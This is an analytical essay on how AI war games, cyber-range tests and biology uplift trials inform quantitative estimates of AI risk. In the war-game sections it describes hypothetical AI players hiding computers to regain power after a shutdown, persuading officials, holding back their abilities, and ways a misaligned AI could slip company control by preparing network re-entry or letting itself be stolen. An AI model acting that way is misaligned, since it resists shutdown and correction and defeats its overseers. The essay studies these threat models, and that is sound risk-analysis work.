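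The players may have been right that the AI would win, but they predicted this after the game. Nobody played out how an AI with a few hidden computers would regain power while governments searched for it. The shutdown may also have taken months partly because of the length of the turns. On the other hand, the players had switched off every other AI that might have helped them find the rogue one, and real governments could make the same mistake.

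Persuasion raises a similar problem. In the game that China's side lost, the AIs gained influence by advising powerful people and exploiting conflicts between them. The participant who described it wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. A human player can't demonstrate superhuman persuasion, so someone has to assume how well it works, and that assumption could decide the game.

A win for the AI is informative when the AI player described a specific plan and the facilitator judged it fairly. If a person could find a winning plan in half an hour, a smarter AI in the same position could probably find one too. A loss is weaker evidence that people would be safe, because the player may have missed a better plan. If nobody could describe how the AI won, the win mostly reflects what the people in the room already believed about superintelligence.

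The person playing the AI can also make it surprisingly cautious. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build more capable successors because they didn't think they could control them. In another, the leading American AI refused to do further research until people it trusted were in charge of the company. In a third, an AI with good intentions held back its abilities to make the transition smoother, but the other players assumed it was plotting against them.

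Real AIs might plausibly refuse to build smarter successors too, because a misaligned AI, like its human developers, would risk creating a successor that doesn't share its goals. But an AI might reason that if it refuses, a competitor's AI will go ahead anyway. Developers would also tend to keep the AIs that cooperate with research and retrain the ones that don't. And an AI slightly smarter than people might work out how to control its successors. The game shows that refusal is a coherent strategy, but not which of these considerations would be strongest in a real AI.

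### Games played by language models

Researchers can avoid some limits of human players by having AI models play instead. Models can play the same game many times, so researchers can calculate how often something happens. But using models brings other problems, as a 2026 dispute about nuclear war games shows.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) summarizes a study by Kenneth Payne in which language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. It also describes an argument by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie that models escalate because the texts they learn from contain much about threats and deterrence and relatively little about how countries calm a crisis.

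League and Dawson got a different result from their own game. Language models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. At first the models chose their own aims, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war and held no demonstrations. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

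They ran each version only a few times, but that is enough to conclude that something about their game or models differed from Payne's study. If the true rate of nuclear use in their first version had been 95%, the chance of three peaceful games in a row would have been about one in 8,000. They can't tell what made the difference, because they changed at least two things at once. Their players had no assigned goals and could make any move they described, while Payne's had goals and chose from a list of options.

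The two explanations are also compatible. A model might not escalate when it has no particular aim, but draw on training texts about nuclear threats once someone tells it to win. In that case, escalation would require both the training texts and the instruction.

Researchers could separate these effects by running the same models with and without an assigned goal, and with and without a list of moves. They could then give the same versions to human players. If people with the same goal used nuclear weapons as often as the models did, the design of the game would be the more likely cause. This still wouldn't show what real leaders would do, because League and Dawson note that games give human players a strong bias toward action too. Doing nothing wastes a player's time, even in a situation where a president might avoid a war that way.

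*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* proposes an online version of the AI Futures Project's game for millions of people, in which language models could play the other characters. That many games would give a very precise win rate. But if a one-sentence instruction can turn peaceful players into aggressive ones, the same sentence could distort every game, and running more games wouldn't reveal the error.

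Leaving out the goals would make Red unrealistic, because real governments have aims. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a George Mason University report on a NATO war game about the Arctic, concludes that a believable AI adversary needs clear and detailed strategic objectives. But the organizers have to decide how ambitious those objectives are and how much Red would sacrifice for them, and with language models as players, that decision may largely determine whether the game ends in war.

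## Where do exercise results enter estimates of AI risk?

No published estimate of AI risk appears to use an exercise win rate as an input. The organizers of AI exercises haven't published win rates, so modelers would have little data to use. Exercises can still affect an estimate indirectly, by shaping a forecaster's story or the judgment of an expert modelers consult. The best-documented effect on official threat assessments comes from a related kind of test, in which an AI model attacks a simulated network that nobody is defending.

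### Forecasts

AI 2027 is the clearest case of a forecast that drew on war games. Hundreds of people played in them, and the AI Futures Project says the games have informed its thinking about how AGI might go. But the scenario's dates and speed of AI progress came from separate forecasts. The version of the game the project describes starts in the scenario's April 2027, so it could have shaped only later events, such as how governments react.

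The AI 2027 project hasn't said which events in its scenario came from which games, so it's hard to know how much the games changed the scenario. The same team produced both, so they aren't independent evidence. If a new game ends the way the scenario does, the most likely reason is that they share assumptions.

An online exchange about the AI 2027 scenario shows how a game can be used in an argument. In the scenario, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 works inside the leading American company. In one of the two endings, a company committee cuts off the AI's copies from their shared memory, and people regain control. A reader asked why such a capable AI would let this happen when it could have prepared a way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or used its influence against the people trying to restrain it.

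One of the scenario's authors replied that none of this had happened in the team's war games, but added that the players may have lacked imagination. The author also gave reasons that didn't depend on the games. The AI might be excellent at research but poor at office politics, for example, and some of the moves might be riskier than the reader thought. The author still called the objection the best the team had received.

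If nobody tried a move in 25 games, the true rate at which such players try it could still be as high as 11%. The relevant number of games is probably smaller, because the AI has a reason to make the move only when people might shut it down. If that threat arose in only five games, the rate could be as high as 45%. Both figures describe how often players might try the move. The games provide no evidence about whether it would work, because no facilitator ever had to rule on it.

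Players may also leave out a defense that might have worked, because they didn't think of it, thought its drawbacks were too great, or had no time for it under the rules. Leaving out a defense makes the attacker look stronger than it should. The untried moves in this exchange would have helped the AI, so their absence made it look weaker. The team could learn more by telling an AI player to try one of these moves, although a facilitator would still have to judge the result.

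### A model of cyberattacks

Other researchers have estimated AI risk with explicit numbers. The nonprofit SaferAI led one such project, in which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. They range from an amateur who alters an invoice to a leading government that spies on a defense target. Each model multiplies four factors:

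expected annual loss = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × P(success) × loss per successful attack

One scenario covers criminals who steal and encrypt a small company's data, then demand a ransom. In the model's baseline without AI, ten groups each attack 200 companies a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and cause losses of about $0.8 million per success. Total losses come to about $102 million a year.

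The figures without AI come from police data, security companies' reports and past cases. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They used two benchmarks, one made of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity specialists answered in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. This took so much work that the specialists covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated five experts with a language model.

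None of these inputs is an exercise win rate. The table gives the simulated experts' estimates, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, for the ransomware scenario with the AI of late 2025. It also lists the features of an exercise that could inflate each factor if someone used its results.

| Factor | Estimate | What could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 4 to 58 groups | A skilled and willing attacker in every run |
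| Attacks per attacker per year | 71 to 588 | Very little, because most exercises follow one attack |
| Chance of success | 0.4% to 15% | Scripted steps, generous rulings, absent defenders |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.3 million to $1.8 million | A late start, or an assumption that backups fail |

Exercise results can distort the estimated chance of success most, because an attacker has to complete every step and small errors in the estimate for each step compound. An attack with six uncertain steps that each work 63% of the time succeeds about 6% of the time. If an expert who has watched many red teams win puts each step at 73%, the estimated chance of success rises to 15% and the expected loss more than doubles. Nobody has measured whether experience of exercises raised the nine specialists' estimates in this way.

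Murray and colleagues sometimes set the success rate of a step, such as scouting the target, at 100%, much as an exercise might script that step to succeed. But they count fewer attacks for groups that fail at scouting, so those failures still lower the total. An exercise that starts after the scouting leaves those failures out, so anyone using its win rate would have to adjust for them.

The models also favor the attacker by assuming that defenders don't improve their defenses in response to AI and that safeguards don't hinder attackers' use of AI. But they leave out entirely new kinds of attack and probably don't capture rare, enormous losses well, which could make their risk estimates too low.

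The results are very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates imply annual losses of between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion with late-2025 AI, most likely about $103 million. If AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range would be $30 million to $2.9 billion, with $196 million most likely. The $102 million figure without AI comes from simple multiplication rather than a simulation, so its closeness to $103 million doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The human specialists expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The choice of experts could therefore matter more than a moderate bias from exercises.

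Estimated losses were higher with late-2025 AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. They were lower in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original data. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

War games might help with a weakness of the models, which don't account for how attackers and defenders would adapt. One critic argued in an online discussion that if attacks became very profitable, many more criminals would launch them, and companies losing money would spend more on defense. A member of the SaferAI team agreed that the models' static nature is probably their biggest drawback. Players on opposing teams react to each other, so a war game could suggest how defenders would adapt, even if its win rate were useless. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet,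 Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that modelers update their estimates with red-team results, so exercises may become a direct input later.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and has AI models attack them. In April 2026 it tested Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

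No defenders were present, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The break-in was thus assumed to have succeeded, as it was when the Pentagon's red teams started inside the network.

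AISI then built harder ranges. In December it reported that two newer OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way through, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

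Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But again, no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% under those conditions. More runs would narrow that range but wouldn't show how often the model would succeed against a defended network. A test without defenders overstates the success rate, but it also misses part of the advantage of speed, because a quick attack gives defenders fewer chances to detect the intruder.

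A newer model's lead over an older one may also shrink when defenders are present. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges in evading detection, they scored 52% and 51%, respectively. If alert defenders make evasion the hardest part of an attack, GPT-6 Astra's advantage could be much smaller than its perfect record on Zero Energy suggests. Irregular still judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

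Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems outside the test ranges during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An AI doesn't have to break into a hardened network if many real ones are easy to enter. Martin also reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at a record rate since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Criminals may need time to adopt new tools, and victims may not have noticed or reported every attack. Still, a prediction of an immediate surge based on the test results would have been wrong.

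### Trials in biology

Trials of AI uplift in biology measure a step that most bioterrorism exercises assume. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

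About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly lowering a novice's chances of success or more than doubling them.

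AI may help more with planning than with laboratory work. In another 2025 trial, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the internet alone scored 25% on average, and those written with the model Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The comparison is imperfect because the two trials used different people, models and scoring, but a better plan doesn't guarantee better laboratory work.

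Neither trial had anyone playing a defender, such as a supplier who might refuse a suspicious order or a police officer who might investigate. This helps the attacker, as it does on AISI's ranges. But the participants also had limited time and less motivation than a real terrorist, and they used models that are now well out of date. The results could therefore overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker today.

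Researchers have begun to connect such results to estimates of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who start from a hypothetical result, such as AI enabling an additional 10% of science and engineering students to make a virus as complex as influenza, and then estimate how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic.

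The earlier example of a terrorist group whose whole plan had a 0.6% chance of working shows how one trial's result would fit into such an estimate. If AI multiplied the group's chance of producing enough of the germ by 1.4 and changed nothing else, the plan's chance of working would rise to 0.84%. Across the trial's plausible range for that multiplier, it would be between 0.44% and 1.6%. The calculation would omit any help with obtaining or spreading the germ and any increase in the number of groups that try.

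### Decisions that followed a test or exercise

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged technical staff to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

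The NCSC had advised AISI on the new ranges, so it knew how the test worked. Its advice to install software fixes quickly also makes sense whether the AI would beat a defended network 20% or 80% of the time. A decision that depends on the exact success rate, such as how much insurance to buy, would need a test with defenders.

Developers also use capability tests to assess threats. In August 2026, OpenAI said that, because of preliminary results, it couldn't rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk. A model at that level could, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models one level lower.

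Live exercises have changed plans too. In 1997 a team from the US National Security Agency broke into Pentagon networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. Officials found that nobody was responsible for defending those networks as a whole, and in 1998 the Pentagon set up a task force to defend them. A real intrusion early that year also contributed to the decision.

The influence of tabletop exercises and war games is often harder to establish. The US government ordered smallpox vaccine for the whole population within months of Dark Winter, but the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters happened in between. The Baltic games reportedly influenced NATO's deployments, but Russia's seizure of Crimea had already alarmed the alliance.

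Evidence is even more limited for AI. CISA's exercises helped it develop a handbook for sharing information about AI incidents, which changed a plan but not an estimate of risk. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027, a forecast that drew on war games. But there appears to be no public record of a government changing its estimate of AI risk because of how an AI tabletop exercise or war game ended.

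### Misuse and takeover

Bias from exercises would be easier to detect in estimates of misuse than in estimates of AI takeover, because misuse has a historical record. Murray and colleagues used this record to check their ransomware model. The ten groups in the model collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, the total is about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. If someone had taken a success rate of 64% from an exercise instead of using 6.4%, the total would have been $6 billion, which is obviously too high.

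The historical record is weaker for biological attacks, but it still limits the estimate. No terrorist has caused an epidemic of a contagious disease in the past 50 years. If conditions had stayed the same throughout, the annual chance of such an epidemic would be at most about 6%. AI could change those conditions, so this limit covers only the risk before AI, and an estimate of how much AI increases the risk has to be added.

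Estimates of AI takeover have no such limit. Nobody has seen an AI seriously attempt to take over a country, so the record is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 100%. Forecasters therefore rely on arguments, scenarios, and indirect evidence such as how AI systems behave in tests. SaferAI's team has said it is taking a much more qualitative approach to loss of control over AI than it took to cyberattacks.

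The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI shows where a war game could enter a takeover estimate. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, all based on judgment:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith multiplied a series of probabilities to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He got about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The fifth probability in the original estimate, 40%, is the chance that AI systems that had already sought power and done enormous damage would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. This is close to what players act out in the AI Futures Project's games. If a series of AI victories in such games persuaded a forecaster to double that number to 80%, the total would double to about 10%, and there are no past takeovers to check the change against.

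Takeover estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, one group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so this is the same pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found with floods and earthquakes. One added clause was enough to produce it, and a four-hour game adds far more detail than that.

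## How can an estimate be corrected for the way an exercise was built?

An analyst can turn an exercise win rate into a rough estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything the organizers decided before play began, especially the steps of the attack or the defense that they scripted to succeed.
2. Take the scripted steps out of the result. The win rate then covers only what people actually played, and each scripted step needs its own estimate from other evidence.
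3. Estimate how often real attempts happen under the conditions in the exercise, and how well attackers would do under other conditions.
4. Compare the answer with the base rate, if there is one.
5. State the range of answers that is still plausible and which inputs cause most of it.

A good checklist for the first step is the list that Weuve and colleagues made to help designers find out why war games fail. It divides a game into its objectives, scenario, database, models, rules, infrastructure (the physical setup), participants, analysis, culture and audience. For each part, a reader can ask whether a different choice would have changed the winner. For example, the scenario might put the attack on a holiday weekend, or the database might contain an outdated figure, like the one that made friendly aircraft only 25% effective at night.

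If the organizers scripted the whole attack, as in CISA's exercise for defense suppliers, the second step leaves no evidence from the exercise, and the analyst has to estimate the attack's chance of success entirely from other evidence.

The third step is to average over the conditions, weighting each by how often real attempts meet it. The organizers' own mix of runs, like the one in the CSIS games about Taiwan, can't supply those weights.

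The fourth step can catch a large error. For example, SaferAI's comparison of its ransomware model with actual ransom payments could have caught one. An AI takeover has no base rate, so the analyst has to skip this step and give a much wider range.

### How much a tilted exercise can teach

A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true by its probability if the second is true.

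Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that attack is easier than defense in some setting. The rules of an exercise favor the attacker, so the red team would win 90% of runs if attack is easier and 80% if it isn't. A red win therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. The 30% belief is equivalent to odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying those odds by 1.125 gives 0.482, which is a probability of 0.482/1.482. A red win raises the belief to only about 33%.

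A blue win is more informative than a red win because the rules made it unlikely. Its ratio of 0.10/0.20, or 0.5, lowers the belief to about 18% and offsets almost six red wins.

The table applies the same calculation to other exercises, always starting from a belief of 30%.

| Exercise | Red's win rate if attack is easier | Red's win rate if it isn't | Belief after a red win | Belief after a blue win |
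|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack scripted to succeed | 100% | 100% | 30% | Cannot happen |
| Rules favor red | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Balanced rules | 70% | 30% | 50% | 16% |
| Rules favor blue | 20% | 10% | 46% | 28% |

A surprising result, such as the attackers' failures in the Digital Pearl Harbor game, is more informative than an expected one, whichever side the rules favor.

The calculation also assumes that people hear about the result whoever wins. If organizers run the tilted exercise three times and announce only that red won at least once, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.999/0.992, or about 1.007, so the announcement should barely change anyone's estimate.

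Nobody knows the two win rates exactly. An analyst who knows that the rules were generous, but not how generous, can try several pairs of rates. If the belief stays between 30% and 35% under all of them, the analyst has learned very little from the exercise and doesn't need to settle on one pair.

### How much a few runs can teach

If red wins four out of four independent runs, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its true win rate extends down to about 40%. At that rate, red would win four in a row 2.6% of the time (0.4^4), close to the 2.5% chance of error the interval allows at each end. Ten wins in ten runs would raise the lower limit to 69%, and 20 in 20 to 83%.

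These limits are too optimistic if the runs aren't independent. Four runs with the same players, the same umpire and nearly the same plan may provide little more evidence than one.

More runs also don't correct an error that all of them share. Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army officer, turned a board game about military supplies into a computer simulation and ran it 1,000 times (Chretien, 2026, *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*). His first version measured supply lines as straight lines, although real convoys can't drive straight through mountains. Other versions produced "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. He learned more from finding these errors than from the final tables of wins and losses.

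A thousand runs are enough to estimate a win rate near 50% to within about three percentage points. But if a faulty supply rule added ten points to one side's win rate, that range would exclude the correct rate.

### Swapping roles

If one team attacks in every run, its win rate reflects both the team's skill and the difficulty of the attack. Organizers can separate these by having the teams swap roles. Suppose the attackers win 90% of runs when the stronger team attacks and 50% when the weaker team does. The average, 70%, is a better estimate for evenly matched opponents than either figure.

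The Soviet army made a partial swap in January 1941, in two large games about a war with Germany. According to *The Red and Blue* (Urcosta, 2024), General Georgy Zhukov commanded Blue, which represented Germany, in the first game. He held off a Soviet advance into East Prussia, then broke through with a counterattack. In the second game, he commanded Soviet forces farther south and won by advancing toward Budapest.

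Zhukov won once mainly by defending and once mainly by attacking, which suggests that the commander mattered more than the role. But the front, the forces and the terrain also changed, so the two games can't show how much of each victory was due to skill. A clean test would have had the commanders switch sides on the same map.

AI agents make clean swaps much easier to run. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) describes 23 matches between two teams given identical vulnerable computers. On each team, one agent tried to break into the opponent's computer while another protected the team's own. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so neither had a better model.

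The attackers got into 13 of the 46 computers, or 28%, in matches that lasted 15 minutes each. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also reports a striking lack of offensive success in similar 20-minute matches between different models. The agents had very little time in both sets of matches.

### Choosing the measure of success first

How well the defenders did in Balassone and colleagues' matches depends heavily on the definition of success.

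| What counts as a successful defense | Share of the 46 computers |
|---|---|
| The attackers never got in | 72% |
| The defender repaired at least one flaw | 54% |
| The defender repaired a flaw and kept the service fully available | 24% |
| The defender did both and the attackers never got in | 15% |

Someone could argue that AI favors defenders by comparing their 54% with the attackers' 28%, or that it favors attackers by using the defenders' 15% instead. Balassone and colleagues guarded against this by settling their statistical plan before they collected data. They found a significant advantage for defenders under the looser standard of repairing a flaw, but no significant difference under the two stricter standards.

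That doesn't show that attack and defense were equally easy. With 46 computers, a statistical test would usually miss a real difference as large as 28% versus 15%. Repairing a flaw and breaking into a computer are also different tasks, so comparing their success rates doesn't directly show who would win a longer contest.

Many war games have no win rate to correct. *Wargames as Data* (2023) observes that researchers who use such games rarely care who wins. If organizers want others to use their results in a risk estimate, they need to define a win before play and record who won after every run.

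### Changing one assumption at a time

In a paired run, organizers repeat an exercise with one assumption changed. In the 2025 reactor exercise, for example, they replayed a scenario with a center that monitored the site's networks. A single pair can suggest how a change works, but measuring its effect takes many pairs.

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used an online war game called SIGNAL to test whether smaller, more specialized nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Three players competed for territory and resources, and two of them had nuclear weapons. In 209 games, their only nuclear weapons were high-yield. In 216 games, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The software randomized the order of turns so that no player could always move first, and the rules didn't require an umpire.

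Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey with similar scenarios. The answers suggested that the additional weapons made escalation more likely, but the effect was weaker in the games. So the form of an exercise can affect the answer even when the question and the change being tested are the same. The players included members of the public recruited online, and the countries were fictional, so neither result shows how much the weapons would influence real leaders.

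Smaller comparisons can use more experienced players. In one set of games, people with military experience had to respond after an enemy shot down an aircraft, which was a drone for some groups and had a crew for others. The groups that lost a drone escalated less, according to War on the Rocks. But only seven groups took part, and measuring an average effect would ideally take hundreds of games, according to the same outlet.

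In-person games take a lot of time, which makes this difficult. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) describes military experiments from 2004 to 2006 that each included 20 to 30 war games, randomly divided into two groups. In one group the blue staff estimated the enemy's position and strength, and in the other a computer program did. Each experiment took about four weeks, including installation and training.

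An experiment of that size can detect only large effects. Suppose red wins 12 of 15 games under one rule and 6 of 15 under another. If the rule made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 6% of the time. Organizers with a limited budget should therefore first test the assumption they expect to have the largest effect.

### More preparation and longer play

The first Soviet game of 1941 shows why preparation and the point at which a game stops matter. Zhukov's Blue forces had strong fortifications in East Prussia and good roads for moving reserves. The attacking Red forces completed many of their early tasks and crossed the Neman River. Then, on August 12 in the game's calendar, Blue used its newly arrived reserves to break Red's front. If the organizers had stopped the game a day earlier, they might well have judged that the attack was succeeding.

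Organizers can avoid depending on one stopping time by recording who is ahead at several fixed points. If red leads after one week but loses after four, the outcome depends on how long the war lasts. Organizers can also give blue a few days to prepare in half the runs and compare the results.

No published exercise appears to have measured the effect of either change across many runs. RAND's Baltic games come close to doing so for preparation, but the NATO force that was in place early was also larger, so the games don't separate the effect of preparation from the effect of size.

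### Independent umpires

A second umpire can rule on the same moves without seeing the first umpire's decisions. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested a version of this with AI umpires. In an exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers, scripted players made 378 moves. For each move, the player claimed a probability of success, and an umpire set a target number for the 20-sided die roll that decided the outcome. Epstein kept every roll the same and changed only the umpire.

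Starting from the rulebook's target made the AI umpire's rulings much more consistent. Running the same umpire again changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it adjusted the rulebook's target, and 14% to 16% when it set the target itself.

A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Of these, 24 went from failure to success and 16 went the other way, so total successes rose only from 271 to 279. The choice of umpire had little effect on the total, but it could still decide a game whose ending depends on one or two moves.

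Rules that are applied consistently can still set the chance of success too high. The players claimed an average chance of success of 58.5%, but under the rulebook the average was 74.3%. The rulebook added a bonus for each argument in favor of a move and subtracted one for each argument against it, so a net bonus of two, for example, raised a claimed chance of 60% to 70%. Epstein measured how much the rulings varied but did not test which were right, so an analyst would still have to check the bonus against real cases.

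### A worked example

Suppose organizers run an exercise in which criminals use an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Red wins eight of ten runs. In every run, the attackers start inside the hospital's network, their software works on its systems, and they strike when nobody is watching for intruders.

The hospital wants to know the chance that one real attempt would succeed, counting from when the criminals first try to get in. An analyst replaces the organizers' assumptions with estimates from security tests, past incidents and expert judgment.

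| Input | In the exercise | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers get into the network | 100%, scripted | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| Their software works on the hospital's systems | 100%, scripted | 70% | 50% to 90% |
| Nobody is watching when they strike | 100% | 60% | 40% to 80% |
| The attack then succeeds if nobody is watching | 80% | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| The attack then succeeds if someone is watching | Not played | 25% | 10% to 50% |

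The corrected estimate is:

0.20 × 0.70 × (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.25) ≈ 0.08

Accounting for the break-in lowers the 80% win rate to 16%. Allowing for software that doesn't work lowers it to 11%, and including attacks that meet an alert defender lowers it to 8%.

The result ranges from about 1% with every input at its lowest plausible value to about 28% with every input at its highest. The five inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a reasonable range is roughly 3% to 16%.

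Next, the analyst checks the base rate. Suppose 3% of comparable attempts succeeded before criminals had such AI, and the analyst thinks AI multiplies the chance of success by between one and three. This gives a range of 3% to 9%, which overlaps with the earlier one, so the analyst might settle on about 6%, with a range from 3% to 12%. A simple formula for combining the two ranges would give a narrower one, but it relies on the ranges being independent, and here the same person's judgment influenced both.

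Uncertainty about how often attackers break in affects the estimate most. If they succeed 35% of the time instead of 20%, the exercise-based estimate rises from 8% to 14%. The hospital would therefore learn more by paying a live red team to try to break in than by running the exercise ten more times. If red won eight of those runs too, the plausible range for its win rate against an unwatched network would narrow only from 44%–97% to 56%–94%.

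### Repeated attempts and adaptation

A flat discount, such as halving the attacker's win rate in every exercise, would be simpler but wouldn't account for how each exercise was built. It would turn a fully scripted success into a 50% estimate, even though that exercise provides no information about the real rate. It would also lower the estimate from an exercise whose rules already helped the defender.

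A flat discount can also make the risk from repeated attempts look negligible. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. In the hospital example, a 6% chance per attempt becomes 46% over ten attempts, and the range from 3% to 12% becomes 26% to 72%.

The attempts might not be independent. If they all depend on the same flaw, and there is a 2% chance that the hospital has it, 50 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. But attackers can learn from failure. If the first attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 90%.

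AI could therefore increase the risk by making attempts cheaper, even if each one is no more likely to succeed. The fastest attack on AISI's undefended Zero Energy network cost about $50, so 50 attempts at that price would cost about $2,500. On a defended network, though, early attempts might alert the defenders and make later ones harder.

Attackers also respond to improvements in defense. Suppose the hospital hires enough staff to watch its network at all times. With the other inputs unchanged, the exercise-based estimate falls from 8% to 3.5%. But if the attackers switch to a supplier with weaker security and double their chance of getting in, the estimate rises to 7%. An estimate for next year should include the attackers' likely responses.

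### Planning for the worst case

A planner can sometimes make a decision without an accurate probability. Suppose a power company can spend $1 million a year to halve the chance of a blackout that would cost $1 billion. The expense is worthwhile if the annual chance of the blackout is above 0.2%, because halving it then saves more than $1 million a year on average. The decision is the same whether the best estimate is 1% or 6%, since both are above that threshold.

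When a loss would be permanent, it can make sense to pay more for a defense than it would save on average. If one blackout would bankrupt a company, many good years can't make up for it. This is a reason to test defenses against a very capable attacker, even if such attackers are rare.

But planners use worst cases to decide how much protection to require, not to estimate how likely those cases are. A regulator might require a reactor's guards to be able to defeat six trained attackers without expecting six to come. If attackers win 80% of exercise runs under worst-case conditions, but only 1% of real attempts happen under those conditions, such attempts contribute 0.8 percentage points to the overall success rate.

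Planners need a better estimate of how likely a disaster is when protecting against it can cause harm, as smallpox vaccination can, or uses money that could prevent other disasters. Planners who always prepare for the worst imaginable case also have no way to choose between two projects when the budget covers only one.

### When the estimate should go up

A correction should raise the risk estimate if the organizers gave the defender more help than the attacker. In both Soviet war games of 1941, for example, the organizers had the Soviet army push back much of the German invasion before the players took over. They also assumed that a Soviet division was one and a half times as strong as a German one. When Germany invaded that June, its army broke through and the Soviet forces retreated in disorder. Anyone using the games to estimate the danger would have needed to add the possibility that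 the border defenses would fail.

An estimate from a short exercise may also need to be corrected upward. In Balassone and colleagues' matches, attackers got in within 15 minutes 28% of the time. At that rate, they would get in within an hour 74% of the time (1 − 0.72^4, using the unrounded rate). The true figure would probably be lower, because defenders would keep repairing flaws, but it could easily be above 28%. Newer models are also much better at hacking than Claude Sonnet 4, although defenders could use them too.

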